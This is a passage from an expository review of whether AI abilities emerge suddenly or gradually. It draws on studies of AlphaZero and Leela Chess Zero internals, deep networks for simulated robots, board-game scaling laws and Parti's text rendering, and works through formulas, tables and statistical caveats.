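AlphaZero adopted the standard openings over 35,000 steps, or 3.5% of its million-step training run, and adopted 1.e4 over 1% of the run. Both changes look nearly vertical on a graph with a linear axis, but McGrath and colleagues describe the length of the run as arbitrary. If they had stopped at 100,000 steps, the change in openings would have filled 35% of the graph's width and looked fairly gradual.

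A ratio avoids this problem. Going from 25,000 to 60,000 steps multiplies the amount of training by 2.4, however long the run goes on afterwards. A logarithmic axis from 1 to a million covers six factors of ten, so the change takes up

$$\frac{\log_{10} 2.4}{6} \approx 6.3\%$$

of its width. That is wider than on the ordinary axis, because this change came early in the run.

The two graphs differ much more in how they show the time before the change. The first 25,000 steps fill 2.5% of the ordinary axis and 73% of the logarithmic one. On the ordinary axis, AlphaZero seems to learn the openings almost immediately and then refine them for nearly all of its training. The logarithmic axis shows a long flat period followed by a jump. Both graphs are accurate, but neither makes it obvious that the rise lasted longer than the wait before it.

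The more useful axis depends on the question. Someone watching this run would see the openings change in a small fraction of the total time, but a developer deciding how long to train the next system would care more about the ratio.

### Gains in playing strength

Concept scores and opening moves are indirect measures of how good AlphaZero was at chess. McGrath and colleagues measured its strength more directly by having checkpoints play each other, with search, at about a second per move. The Elo formula, rearranged, turns an expected score *E* into a rating gap:

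$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{E}{1-E}\right)$$

The step-64,000 version scored 0.891 against the step-32,000 version in tactical openings. The ratio of 0.891 to 0.109 is about 8.17, which gives the 365-point lead mentioned earlier. The step-128,000 version then won 53.7% of its games against the step-64,000 version and drew 33.8%, for a score of 0.706 and a lead of 152 points.

Strength grew more slowly as training went on, whether measured per doubling of training or per step. The gain per doubling fell from 365 points to 152. The second doubling took twice as many steps, so the gain per thousand steps fell by a larger factor, from 11.4 points to 2.4. The pattern was similar in quieter, positional openings, with gains of 343 and 123 points for the two doublings.

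These ratings start at 32,000 steps, by which point the concept scores were rising and the network was adopting standard openings. They show the slowdown after the burst of learning, but not whether playing strength was flat before the burst.

Part of the slowdown may also come from the training schedule. McGrath and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's parameters, to a tenth of its previous value at 100,000 steps, and did so three more times by 700,000. Smaller updates would tend to make later changes more gradual, regardless of how much the network still had to learn about chess. The contrast between the fast start and the hundreds of thousands of steps of slow refinement is real, but the schedule probably exaggerates it.

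### Repeat runs and a grandmaster's assessment

In hide-and-seek, runs with the same rules differed in whether agents ever discovered ramps, as one would expect of a skill that depends on a lucky accident. But when McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second AlphaZero run with a different random start, the concepts developed in much the same way. Although two runs are a small sample, the timing should have varied widely if learning each concept had depended on a rare event. A steady build-up of prerequisites would better explain the similarity.

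The network's range of first moves narrowed in a similar way in three training runs. At the start, the network spread its probability roughly evenly over White's 20 possible moves. By the end, its uncertainty was equal to choosing among about seven equally likely moves in two runs and eight in the third. In human chess, by contrast, nearly all recorded games before 1800 began with 1.e4, and players took up a wider range of openings later.

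The runs differed in some details. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two sound replies on the third move. Two of the four runs gave one reply over 85% of the probability, and the other two gave a similar share to the alternative. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so each run apparently came to favor one more or less by chance.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, provided a check that did not rely on probes. He looked at 100 randomly chosen games from each of three pairings of checkpoints and described how the players differed. He had not yet seen the other quantitative results, but he apparently knew which checkpoint was which.

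Kramnik thought that the step-16,000 version had a crude sense of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the step-32,000 version had a solid grasp of it. He found the step-64,000 version somewhat stronger than its predecessor in everything, but mainly in king safety. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero had become much better at judging which attacks would work. This agrees well with the value output, where material came first and king safety later. Kramnik also described broad, continuing improvement. For example, AlphaZero's understanding of king safety was still getting deeper long after the probes first detected the concept.

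He also had the impression that tactical skill came before positional skill. The Elo gains are slightly larger in tactical openings, by 22 points for the first doubling and 29 for the second, but McGrath and colleagues call this only circumstantial evidence.

### Concepts that the probes missed

Throughout training, the probes did poorly at predicting the number of a player's pawns that stand on the same colour of square as their bishop, and scores for a few other concepts stayed near zero. Many of these concepts concerned pawns. These concepts may not have been useful to the network, or the sparse probes may have been too restricted to find them. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a threat to the queen at the queen's square. A probe with few non-zero weights would cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss threats on the others, even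 though the network contained the full information.

A score can also fall as the network improves. In well-trained networks, threats were easiest to read in the early blocks and much harder to read in the later ones. The later blocks had presumably used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The probes therefore show when a concept becomes readable by a weighted sum, which may not be when the network acquired it.

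Another limitation is that McGrath and colleagues took all their concepts from Stockfish or human chess theory. If AlphaZero went on to learn other concepts, the probe scores would level off while learning continued.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for ideas of this kind. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search favoured with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the activations that separated them. They then tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the remaining candidates because these fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's own.

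Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set. The share of puzzles on which they chose AlphaZero's move rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Each set had only 12 puzzles, or 16 for the last player, so the gains in correct answers were five, three, two and one. No comparison group practised without seeing the solutions. The result suggests, but does not establish, that AlphaZero was still learning substantial things late in training, when probes for familiar concepts showed little further change.

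After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples of one concept, the weaker version of AlphaZero did as well on new examples as it would have after 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. A concept that takes most of a run to appear may therefore be quite easy to learn but come up too rarely in ordinary games. Kanitscheider and Edwards found something similar in hide-and-seek when they let a teacher choose the starting layouts.

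### When a concept is readable but not used

A successful probe shows that activations vary along with a concept, but not that the network uses the concept to choose a move, or even that it represents that concept rather than something that usually accompanies it. Networks can rely heavily on patterns common in their training games. For example, the network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

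Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested both whether a network contains information about a concept and whether it uses that information. They studied a version of AlphaZero that learned Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of pieces. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, in which two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells. If the opponent takes one, the player can take the other.

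Lovering and colleagues trained probes for nine such concepts at 21 checkpoints. As a control, they scrambled the boards in a consistent way, which kept the information in each board but removed any meaningful Hex pattern. They also set up positions in which the agent would win if it used a given concept correctly and lose if it didn't.

Lovering and colleagues found that, for most concepts, the behaviour appeared before the information, the reverse of what one might expect. The agent began to do better on the playing tests about halfway through training, and the probe scores improved after that. The complete agent, with search, also improved before the network on its own. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the agent discovered the concepts by searching ahead, and that the network learned them later because it is trained to match the search's choices.

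The correct move's score rose relative to the alternatives well before the agent chose that move reliably. For the bridge, this early progress led to successful play about 60% of the way through training. Suppose the correct move's probability climbs steadily from 1% to 40% while a bad move stays at 30%. An agent that always picks the most likely move will play the bad one until the correct move passes 30%, then switch all at once. Lovering and colleagues checked whether the agent had spent the early period learning which cells touch each other, but found that it learned this only after its play had begun to improve.

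McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network without its search. Given the Hex result, the full program might have been acting on threats or king safety before 32,000 steps. If so, the rise in probe scores would show when the network learned these concepts, which would be later than when the full program began using them.

The Hex agent also never fully learned to avoid dead cells, which are empty cells that can no longer affect the result. At the end of training, it still played in them in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it had no reason to avoid them, since a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided. An agent can therefore learn a concept late or not at all because the game doesn't reward it, as when the simulated cars ignored stop lines.

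Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed a network's internals to see what would happen, which neither the chess probes nor the Hex tests did. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their probes recovered the agent's plans by predicting, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction.

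To check that the agent relied on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for the long route to the agent's activations. Depending on the layer, the agent followed the long route in 90–99% of levels when the pattern was for its own path, and in 56–81% when it was for a box's path. Patterns from untrained probes had this effect much less often.

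Bush and colleagues also followed the agent's plans through the first 50 million of 250 million training moves, with a checkpoint every million. At each checkpoint, they made the agent stand still for the first five moves of a level, which gave it extra time to compute, and counted how many more levels it solved. The agent began to benefit reliably from the extra time only once its plans had become clearly readable. The readability of the plans and the benefit from extra time developed together, but the paper plots them against each other rather than against time, so the graph doesn't show how suddenly either appeared.

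### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

McGrath and colleagues found one sign that AlphaZero's network plans ahead without its search. Using probes, they could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Later studies found more such signs in Leela Chess Zero, a stronger open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed Leela's search and gave the network 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't. In these puzzles, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy from the network's activations in the starting position. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random parameters.

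Jenner and colleagues then tested whether Leela used this information. They made a small change to the board, recorded the resulting activations and copied them, one square at a time, into the network's calculation for the original board. Replacing the activations on the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, this typically cut the probability of the correct first move from, for example, 50% to 13%. In such puzzles, Leela's choice of a move evidently depends on information it has computed about a later one.

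Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect further, to the player's third and fourth moves, although the evidence for the fourth was weak. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines of play and that how it looks ahead depends strongly on the type of position.

A network may find the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly into its final move-choosing stage to see which move it would have picked at that point. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move, often a sacrifice, but the full network chose a safer one. Leela's look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and its value output rated the correct move above its chosen move in 97% of them. When Sandmann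 and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

Leela's playing strength also rises steeply towards the end of the network. Its rating is 993 when the move comes from the sixth layer, 1,117 from the twelfth, and 2,268 from the complete 15-layer network. These ratings compare layers within one trained network, so they don't show how fast the network improved during training.

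The Leela studies all examined finished networks, so they can't show when look-ahead developed or whether it developed suddenly. But they may help explain how an ability could appear abruptly. If later layers can suppress a correct answer, an ability could develop gradually inside a network and show up in its play only when the suppression weakens. Testing this would require repeating the measurements at many checkpoints of a training run, as researchers have done for hidden abilities in small image models.

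## Comparisons of small and large models: game agents, simulated robots and image generators

Researchers train networks of several sizes on the same task and compare the results, because following one network through training can't show what a larger one would have learned. Wei and colleagues identified emergent abilities in language models the same way. Outside language models, the clearest recent jumps in ability with network size come from simulated robots.

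### Deeper networks for simulated robots

Reinforcement learning for simulated robots typically uses networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of up to 1,024 layers. The robots were a mechanical arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each had to reach a goal, such as a spot on the far side of a maze, and was scored by how many of 1,000 time steps it spent near the goal.

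The robots learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, in which nobody demonstrates the task or gives hints along the way. A network called the critic learns from recordings of the robot's own attempts. For a given situation and action from one attempt, it receives a set of candidate later situations. One of them really did come later in that attempt, and the others come from different attempts. The critic gives each candidate *g* a score *f*(*s*, *a*, *g*), which should be high if taking action *a* in situation *s* tends to lead to *g*. Training minimises

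$$-\log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g^{+})}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where *g*<sup>+</sup> is the real later situation and the sum runs over all the candidates. With 512 candidates, a critic that scores them all equally has a loss of log 512, or about 6.2, and one that reliably picks out the real one has a loss near zero. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the robot's goal. Failed attempts are useful too, because they show how to get to wherever the robot ended up.

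Wang and colleagues deepened the actor and the critic together, using 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on ten tasks. These are some of the results:

| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid (no maze) | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
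| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 2 to 50 times, but the full range is 1.8 to 1,051 times. The largest ratio comes from one of the least impressive results. The 4-layer humanoid almost never reached the goal in the Big Maze, so a gain of 59 time steps produced that ratio, while the arm's gain of 454 time steps produced a ratio of only 2.5. Almost any progress looks abrupt on a measure that starts near zero, as with the scooters that AI Impacts set aside.

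The scores often rose sharply at a particular number of layers, which Wang and colleagues call the critical depth. It was 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze, where a wall stands between the robot and its goal. The robots' behaviour also changed with depth. Without a maze, the 4-layer humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while the 16-layer one walked there upright. In the U-Maze, the 64-layer humanoid still struggled at the wall and collapsed despite its sharply higher score, but the 256-layer one vaulted over the wall, or sat on top and wriggled across. Performance in the U-Maze was still improving at 1,024 layers.

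Part of the explanation may be what the critic learns. In one of the ant's mazes, the 4-layer critic's scores depended roughly on straight-line distance to the goal, even with a wall in the way, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the route through the maze. A robot guided by straight-line distance gets stuck at the wall however precisely its critic has learned that distance, so the robot's performance can stay low until the critic starts to reflect the layout.

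Deeper networks also collect better experience. To separate this from their greater capacity to learn, Wang and colleagues had one network control the robot while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from its recordings. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the controlling network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. A deep network therefore needs good data to learn well, and a shallow network doesn't collect such data. Better data and better learning could reinforce each other and turn a moderate advantage into a large gap in the final score, much as a few successful ramp attacks gave the seekers in hide-and-seek more to learn from. Consistent with this, extra depth helped little when the networks learned from a fixed set of recordings. In two of three such tasks, performance fell drastically between 4 and 64 layers.

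Performance seems to improve more gradually with the number of layers in another of the paper's tests. Wang and colleagues trained ants only on goals up to 3 units away, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away around a wall. The ants reached only the nearest test goal with 4 layers, had moderate success with 16, and sometimes reached the farthest goal with 64.

### How the critical depth depends on the method

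On Humanoid U-Maze, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, did about as well with a network of ordinary size as the contrastive agent did with 64 layers. The jump at the critical depth of 64 therefore shows what contrastive learning needed to solve the task, not that the task is too hard for a shallow network.

Wang and colleagues found that SAC and two related methods gained nothing from going beyond four layers. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, also note that the non-contrastive methods tested before theirs had not consistently benefited from depth. Their own method is non-contrastive and does benefit. Its critic predicts when the robot will reach the goal. For each time step *k*, it estimates the probability *h*(*k*) that the robot arrives at that step, given that it hasn't arrived already. The probability that it is still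 on its way after step *t* is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr)$$

For instance, if the robot has a 10% chance of arriving at each step, the chance that it has not arrived after ten steps is 35%.

With 32 layers, this method beat the 64-layer contrastive agents by a wide margin on 7 of 12 tasks. On Arm Push Easy, it got a near-perfect score with 4 layers, while contrastive learning needed 16 to do about as well. Some improvements were still abrupt. Performance jumped between 4 and 8 layers on a task where the arm picks objects out of a bin, and the humanoid began to succeed at 8 layers.

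Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also trained the humanoid to reach the goal but not to stay there. It reached the goal in under 40% of attempts with 4 layers and in 100% with 32. But its time at the goal, the measure Wang and colleagues used, stayed close to zero at every depth because it lunged at the goal and fell over.

Changes to contrastive learning itself can also lower the depth it needs. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found a flaw in how it handles attempts that end in a fall. The method gives a short recording that ends in a fall as much influence as a long, safe one, so robots can learn to repeat dangerous actions. Li and colleagues instead weight a recording with *L* remaining steps before a fall by

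$$Z = 1-\gamma^{L}$$

where *γ* is 0.99. A recording with 20 steps left before a fall gets a weight of 0.18, and one with 500 steps left gets 0.99. They also added an estimate of the robot's chance of surviving to the score that the actor tries to maximise, and this second change accounted for most of the improvement. With both changes, 8 layers did at least as well as 64 layers of the original method on every task in their depth comparison. These tasks had more slippery ground than Wang and colleagues' versions, so falls mattered more.

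In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), agents learned from sequences of three actions instead of single ones. On Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network trained this way performed about as well as a 16-layer network trained in the usual way.

A critical depth therefore depends on both the task and the method, just as the size needed to do arithmetic differed between LaMDA and GPT-3. Someone who had tested only 4-layer contrastive agents on Arm Push Easy might have expected good performance to require a much larger network, but training a 4-layer network in a different way was enough.

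### Smooth scaling in board games

Board games give much smoother results. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play the connection game Hex. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints and had them play one another. The learning rate, batch size and amount of search per move stayed the same throughout.

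Before the project, Jones didn't know whether performance would show "spikes", which might have meant that a network had hit on some key insight, but it showed none. On each board, the best agents played no better than random until they had received a minimum amount of training computation. Their strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation until they reached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the minimum by about four and the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. A curve fitted to results on the small boards also predicted results on larger ones well. A researcher with a small budget might see no improvement on a 9×9 board, but could still estimate from smaller boards how much computation it would take for improvement to begin.

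Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularity in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They express playing strength as a positive number *γ*, defined so that player *i*'s expected score against player *j* is

$$E_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

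An Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, *r* = 400 log<sub>10</sub> *γ*. If Elo rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in some resource *X*, then strength follows a power law,

$$\gamma \propto X^{\alpha}$$

and the gain per tenfold increase is 400*α* points. Neumann and Gros measured *α* for the number of parameters and for training computation, and they estimate from Jones's data that the exponent for computation in Hex is about 1.3. The last column of the table follows from the formulas.

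| Game | Resource | Exponent *α* | Elo gain for ten times as much | Expected score against an opponent with half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Computation | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
| Connect Four | Computation | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | Computation | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Connect Four | Parameters | 0.88 | 352 | 65% |
| Pentago | Parameters | 0.87 | 348 | 65% |

Jones rounds the score in Hex to two-thirds and notes that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice its opponent's computation wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training may give an agent a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, but says the match may be a coincidence. Neumann and Gros later found smaller exponents, which is evidence against a universal two-thirds rule.

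In Connect Four and Pentago, the trend flattened only when agents came close to perfect play. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that playing strength may have no ceiling in some games whose best strategy is unknown. The effect of search during play can also be predictable. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used a smooth curve that allows for bends to extrapolate accurately how one of Jones's Hex agents would improve with more search.

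These findings conflict with the robot results less than they seem to. Neumann and Gros varied the width of their networks from 4 to 256 neurons per layer but kept the number of layers fixed. They trained each network for 10,000 steps, mostly with default settings. On the three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared width with depth, doubling the number of layers from 4 to 8 helped more than making each layer eight times as wide. Neumann and Gros could therefore have missed a jump that comes with adding layers.

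Jones did vary depth, but plots only the best result that any network achieved with each amount of computation. One type of network can therefore improve suddenly without causing a jump in the curve, if another type was already about as good. The curve would still show a sudden improvement if all the networks needed a certain amount of computation to make it.

The game results also reflect small improvements, because an agent that avoids one more blunder per game will win slightly more often against opponents near its own level. But a humanoid that gets a little closer to the wall before falling still scores zero. Learning to drive and learning to use a ramp differed in the same way.

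Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that agents playing Checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, improved with network size up to a point and then abruptly got worse. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted further improvement. Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger, so perfect play wasn't the limit. Unusually, many different games of Checkers or Oware converge on a small set of endings, so late positions appear very often in the training data. Neumann and Gros present evidence that the larger networks got better at these positions and worse at early ones, which matter more for winning.

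### Changes in skill beneath a smooth trend

A smooth overall trend can also hide abrupt changes in what agents do. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) looked for predictable trends in two single-player video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the exploration and combat game Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings without opponents, they had every agent play the same 1,024 levels. For each pair of agents, whichever scored higher on a level won that level.

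They fitted a trend to training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> computing operations, then tested it on runs up to 100 times larger.

| Game | Operations | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2,267 | 2,186 |

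Both predictions were fairly good, though about 80 points too high for the largest runs. The average number of points per game was much harder to predict. In Craftax, the same kind of trend line didn't even fit the smaller runs.

Zheng and colleagues also saw a reversal among smaller Craftax runs. The larger of two networks did better with 10<sup>14</sup> operations, the smaller with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and the larger again with 10<sup>15</sup>. They suspect that a change of skill caused this. At first, agents earned points by fighting enemies and rarely found their way into the dungeon. By 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, they had learned to enter it and had started to avoid fights. Because the agents were replacing one skill with another, extra capacity was of little use, and the smaller network got more practice from the same computation.

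Behaviour changed markedly over a threefold increase in computation, in a game where overall Elo was predictable at larger scales. The Elo trend covers only runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations or more, by which point the larger network was ahead again. Because of the reversal, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every game. A smooth Elo curve is therefore weak evidence that each underlying skill grew smoothly.

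Their largest Craftax run also scored 54.0% on the game's standard measure, after training on 135 billion frames. The best published result had been 20.6%, from an agent trained on 4 billion frames. The new score would be a large jump on a graph of the best Craftax scores by date, but the run falls slightly below the trend on a graph of Elo against computation.

### Parti's four sizes

The image generator Parti is a well-known example of a visual ability appearing with scale, because only its largest version wrote "Very Deep Learning" correctly. Yu and colleagues trained all four sizes on the same mix of data and found that larger models had a lower training loss, meaning they predicted the next image token better.

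They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. The last column of the table shows the average drop in FID each time the number of parameters doubles.

| Parameters | FID | Drop per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | – |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 3.1 |
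| 3 billion | 8.10 | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 0.3 |

Scaling improved this score less and less. The step from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, where correct lettering appeared, improved it least.

Yu and colleagues also showed raters pairs of images from the two largest models for about 1,600 prompts, with five raters for each pair. Most raters chose the 20-billion-parameter model's image as more realistic for 56.8% of prompts and as the better match to the prompt for 62.7%. Google Research's website for Parti gives higher figures for this comparison, 63.2% and 75.9%, but in the paper those are the results of a different test, which compared the largest model with a system that looked up the closest image in the training data. The paper describes the tests in more detail, so the lower figures, which indicate a clear but moderate improvement, are probably correct.

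The larger model's advantage in matching the prompt was especially clear for prompts involving writing and symbols. But the raters judged how well the whole image matched the prompt, so an image with perfect spelling could lose because it left out an object, and one with a misspelled word could win if the other model's lettering was worse.

The more direct evidence on lettering consists of example pictures. One prompt describes a kangaroo with a sign on its chest that says "Welcome Friends!" The 20-billion-parameter model spelled the sign correctly, but the 3-billion-parameter model didn't. Yu and colleagues chose the prompts, but another network automatically picked the picture that best matched each prompt from the 16 made by each size of model. The paper's comparison of sizes doesn't include the share of words or signs that each model spelled correctly. The claim that spelling appeared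 between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters is therefore based on a few pictures and on the raters' broader preferences.

Picking from 16 images can also make improvement look more sudden. Suppose that a model spells a sign correctly in a fraction *p* of its images, and that the automatic picker always finds a correct one if there is one. The chosen image is then correct with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

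This is 15% when *p* is 1%, 56% when *p* is 5% and 97% when *p* is 20%, so a model that still misspells four signs out of five would look almost perfect. The real picker surely misses some correct images, so the effect is probably smaller, but in the same direction.

The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, spelled some signs correctly but had not learned to spell reliably. Yu and colleagues call its text rendering "hit-or-miss" and note that it commonly got a few characters wrong even with simple prompts. Longer and more complicated prompts produced more errors.

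Other abilities changed over the same range. When prompted for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion-parameter model drew a convincing car that never existed, apparently a combination of several 1960s sports cars. Only the largest model drew the correct car. Scoring the images as right or wrong would show a jump here, while rating how closely the car resembles a Porsche would show steady progress.

The four models differed in more than total size. Yu and colleagues gave the 750-million-parameter model three times as many layers in the decoder, which produces the image, as the 350-million-parameter model, but kept the text encoder's dimensions the same. Between the 3-billion and 20-billion-parameter models, the encoder grew roughly fivefold and the decoder roughly sevenfold, judging by the number and width of their layers. The largest model's text encoder was also pretrained on text, although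 this helped only marginally in tests with the 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison can't show whether better lettering came from the encoder, the decoder or both.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested versions of Google's diffusion model Imagen, varying the size of the text encoder and the size of the image part separately. Enlarging the text encoder improved image quality and the match to the prompt much more than enlarging the image part did. These scores were for whole images, so they don't show when correct spelling appeared. They suggest, though, that a model's total number of parameters may be the wrong measure of size for an ability that depends heavily on one component.

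### What a few widely spaced sizes can show

Nobody knows how a model between Parti's two largest sizes would have spelled. The table gives two invented possibilities for the share of signs a model spells correctly. In one, accuracy follows a steep but smooth curve,

$$\frac{1}{1+(8/N)^4}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. In the other, it switches from 0% to 100% at 7 billion.

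| Parameters | Did Yu and colleagues train this size? | Steep curve | Sudden switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 million | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | Yes | 2% | 0% |
| 6 billion | No | 24% | 0% |
| 8 billion | No | 50% | 100% |
| 12 billion | No | 84% | 100% |
| 20 billion | Yes | 98% | 100% |

At the model sizes that exist, the two columns differ by at most two percentage points. A single image per model isn't enough to tell them apart, and even hundreds might not be. The difference would still matter to a developer, because on the steep curve a 6-billion-parameter model gets about one sign in four right, which gives some warning of what a larger model will do, while the sudden switch gives no warning.

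With only one picture per prompt, even a modest improvement can look like a jump. Suppose that the chosen image is correct 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% of the time at the four sizes. For any one prompt, the chance that the three smaller models fail and the largest succeeds is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \approx 41\%$$

So the pattern in the kangaroo pictures would be quite likely even if the largest model were only three times as reliable as the next. Two prompts with the same pattern are better evidence, but both would still show it about 17% of the time if success on one didn't affect success on the other.

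Wang and colleagues' results with simulated robots are stronger evidence, because each robot has a numerical score and the paper compares more sizes. But the gaps between depths are still wide. Their networks are built from blocks of four layers, so in Ant Big Maze no depth was possible between the one-block and two-block networks. In Humanoid U-Maze, they skipped seven possible depths between 32 and 64 layers. A critical depth of 64 therefore means that the score rose sharply between 32 and 64 layers, but it might have risen a little with each added block.

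The smoothest results in this section come from studies with far more data points than the others. Jones had 2,800 checkpoints, and Neumann and Gros rated more than 2,000 agents and repeated each training run six times. Some of the apparent difference between games and image generators may therefore come from how many models researchers trained.

One more Parti model, with about 7.7 billion parameters, would be enough to distinguish the two columns of the table. This size is midway between the two largest models on a logarithmic scale. The model would spell about half the signs correctly under the steep curve and all of them under the sudden switch.

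## Experiments on the text encoder: why image models learned to spell

Comparing Parti's sizes does not show whether the text encoder or the image part improved the lettering. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly by changing the encoder in a set of image generators modelled on Imagen and keeping the rest of the training the same. They concluded that image generators spelled badly in large part because they received no direct information about the letters in their prompts.

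### Words without letters

Before a prompt reaches the text encoder, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each chunk with a number. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair. Frequent words therefore become single chunks, while rare words stay in several pieces. In T5, the Google language model that supplies Imagen's text encoder, 87% of the most common English words are single chunks.

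If "stomach" is chunk number 9,127, nothing about that number indicates that the word has seven letters or starts with an *s*. An encoder that receives text as chunk numbers is character-blind, while a character-aware one receives the letters themselves or the bytes that encode them. The encoders of DALL-E 2, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion were all character-blind.

This hardly matters for drawing a stomach, which depends on the word's meaning, but writing the word on a sign takes seven letters in the right order. The input does determine the letters, because number 9,127 always stands for the same string. But the model can't work them out from the number, so it has to learn the spelling of each chunk separately from whatever clues its training data contains.

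### A spelling test for encoders

Liu and colleagues first tested encoders on text alone. In their test, WikiSpell, a model receives a word from Wiktionary and must output the same word with spaces between its letters. They sorted the words into five groups by how often each word occurs on the web and drew 1,000 test words from each group.

They compared T5 with ByT5, a related model that reads bytes. In the main test they froze the encoder and trained only the part of the model that writes the answer, using 10,000 words that were not in the test. The model therefore had to spell new words mostly from information already in the encoder. The table gives exact-match accuracy for four sizes of each model, from 250 million to 11 billion parameters for T5 and from 300 million to 13 billion for ByT5.

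| Encoder | Words | Base | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (character-blind) | Most common 1% | 14% | 12% | 50% | 66% |
| T5 (character-blind) | Rarest half | 29% | 22% | 64% | 65% |
| ByT5 (character-aware) | Most common 1% | 97% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| ByT5 (character-aware) | Rarest half | 97% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

A plot of only the first row would show spelling improve abruptly at the third size, where the score rises from 12% to 50%. ByT5 has no such jump because its smallest version already spells almost everything correctly.

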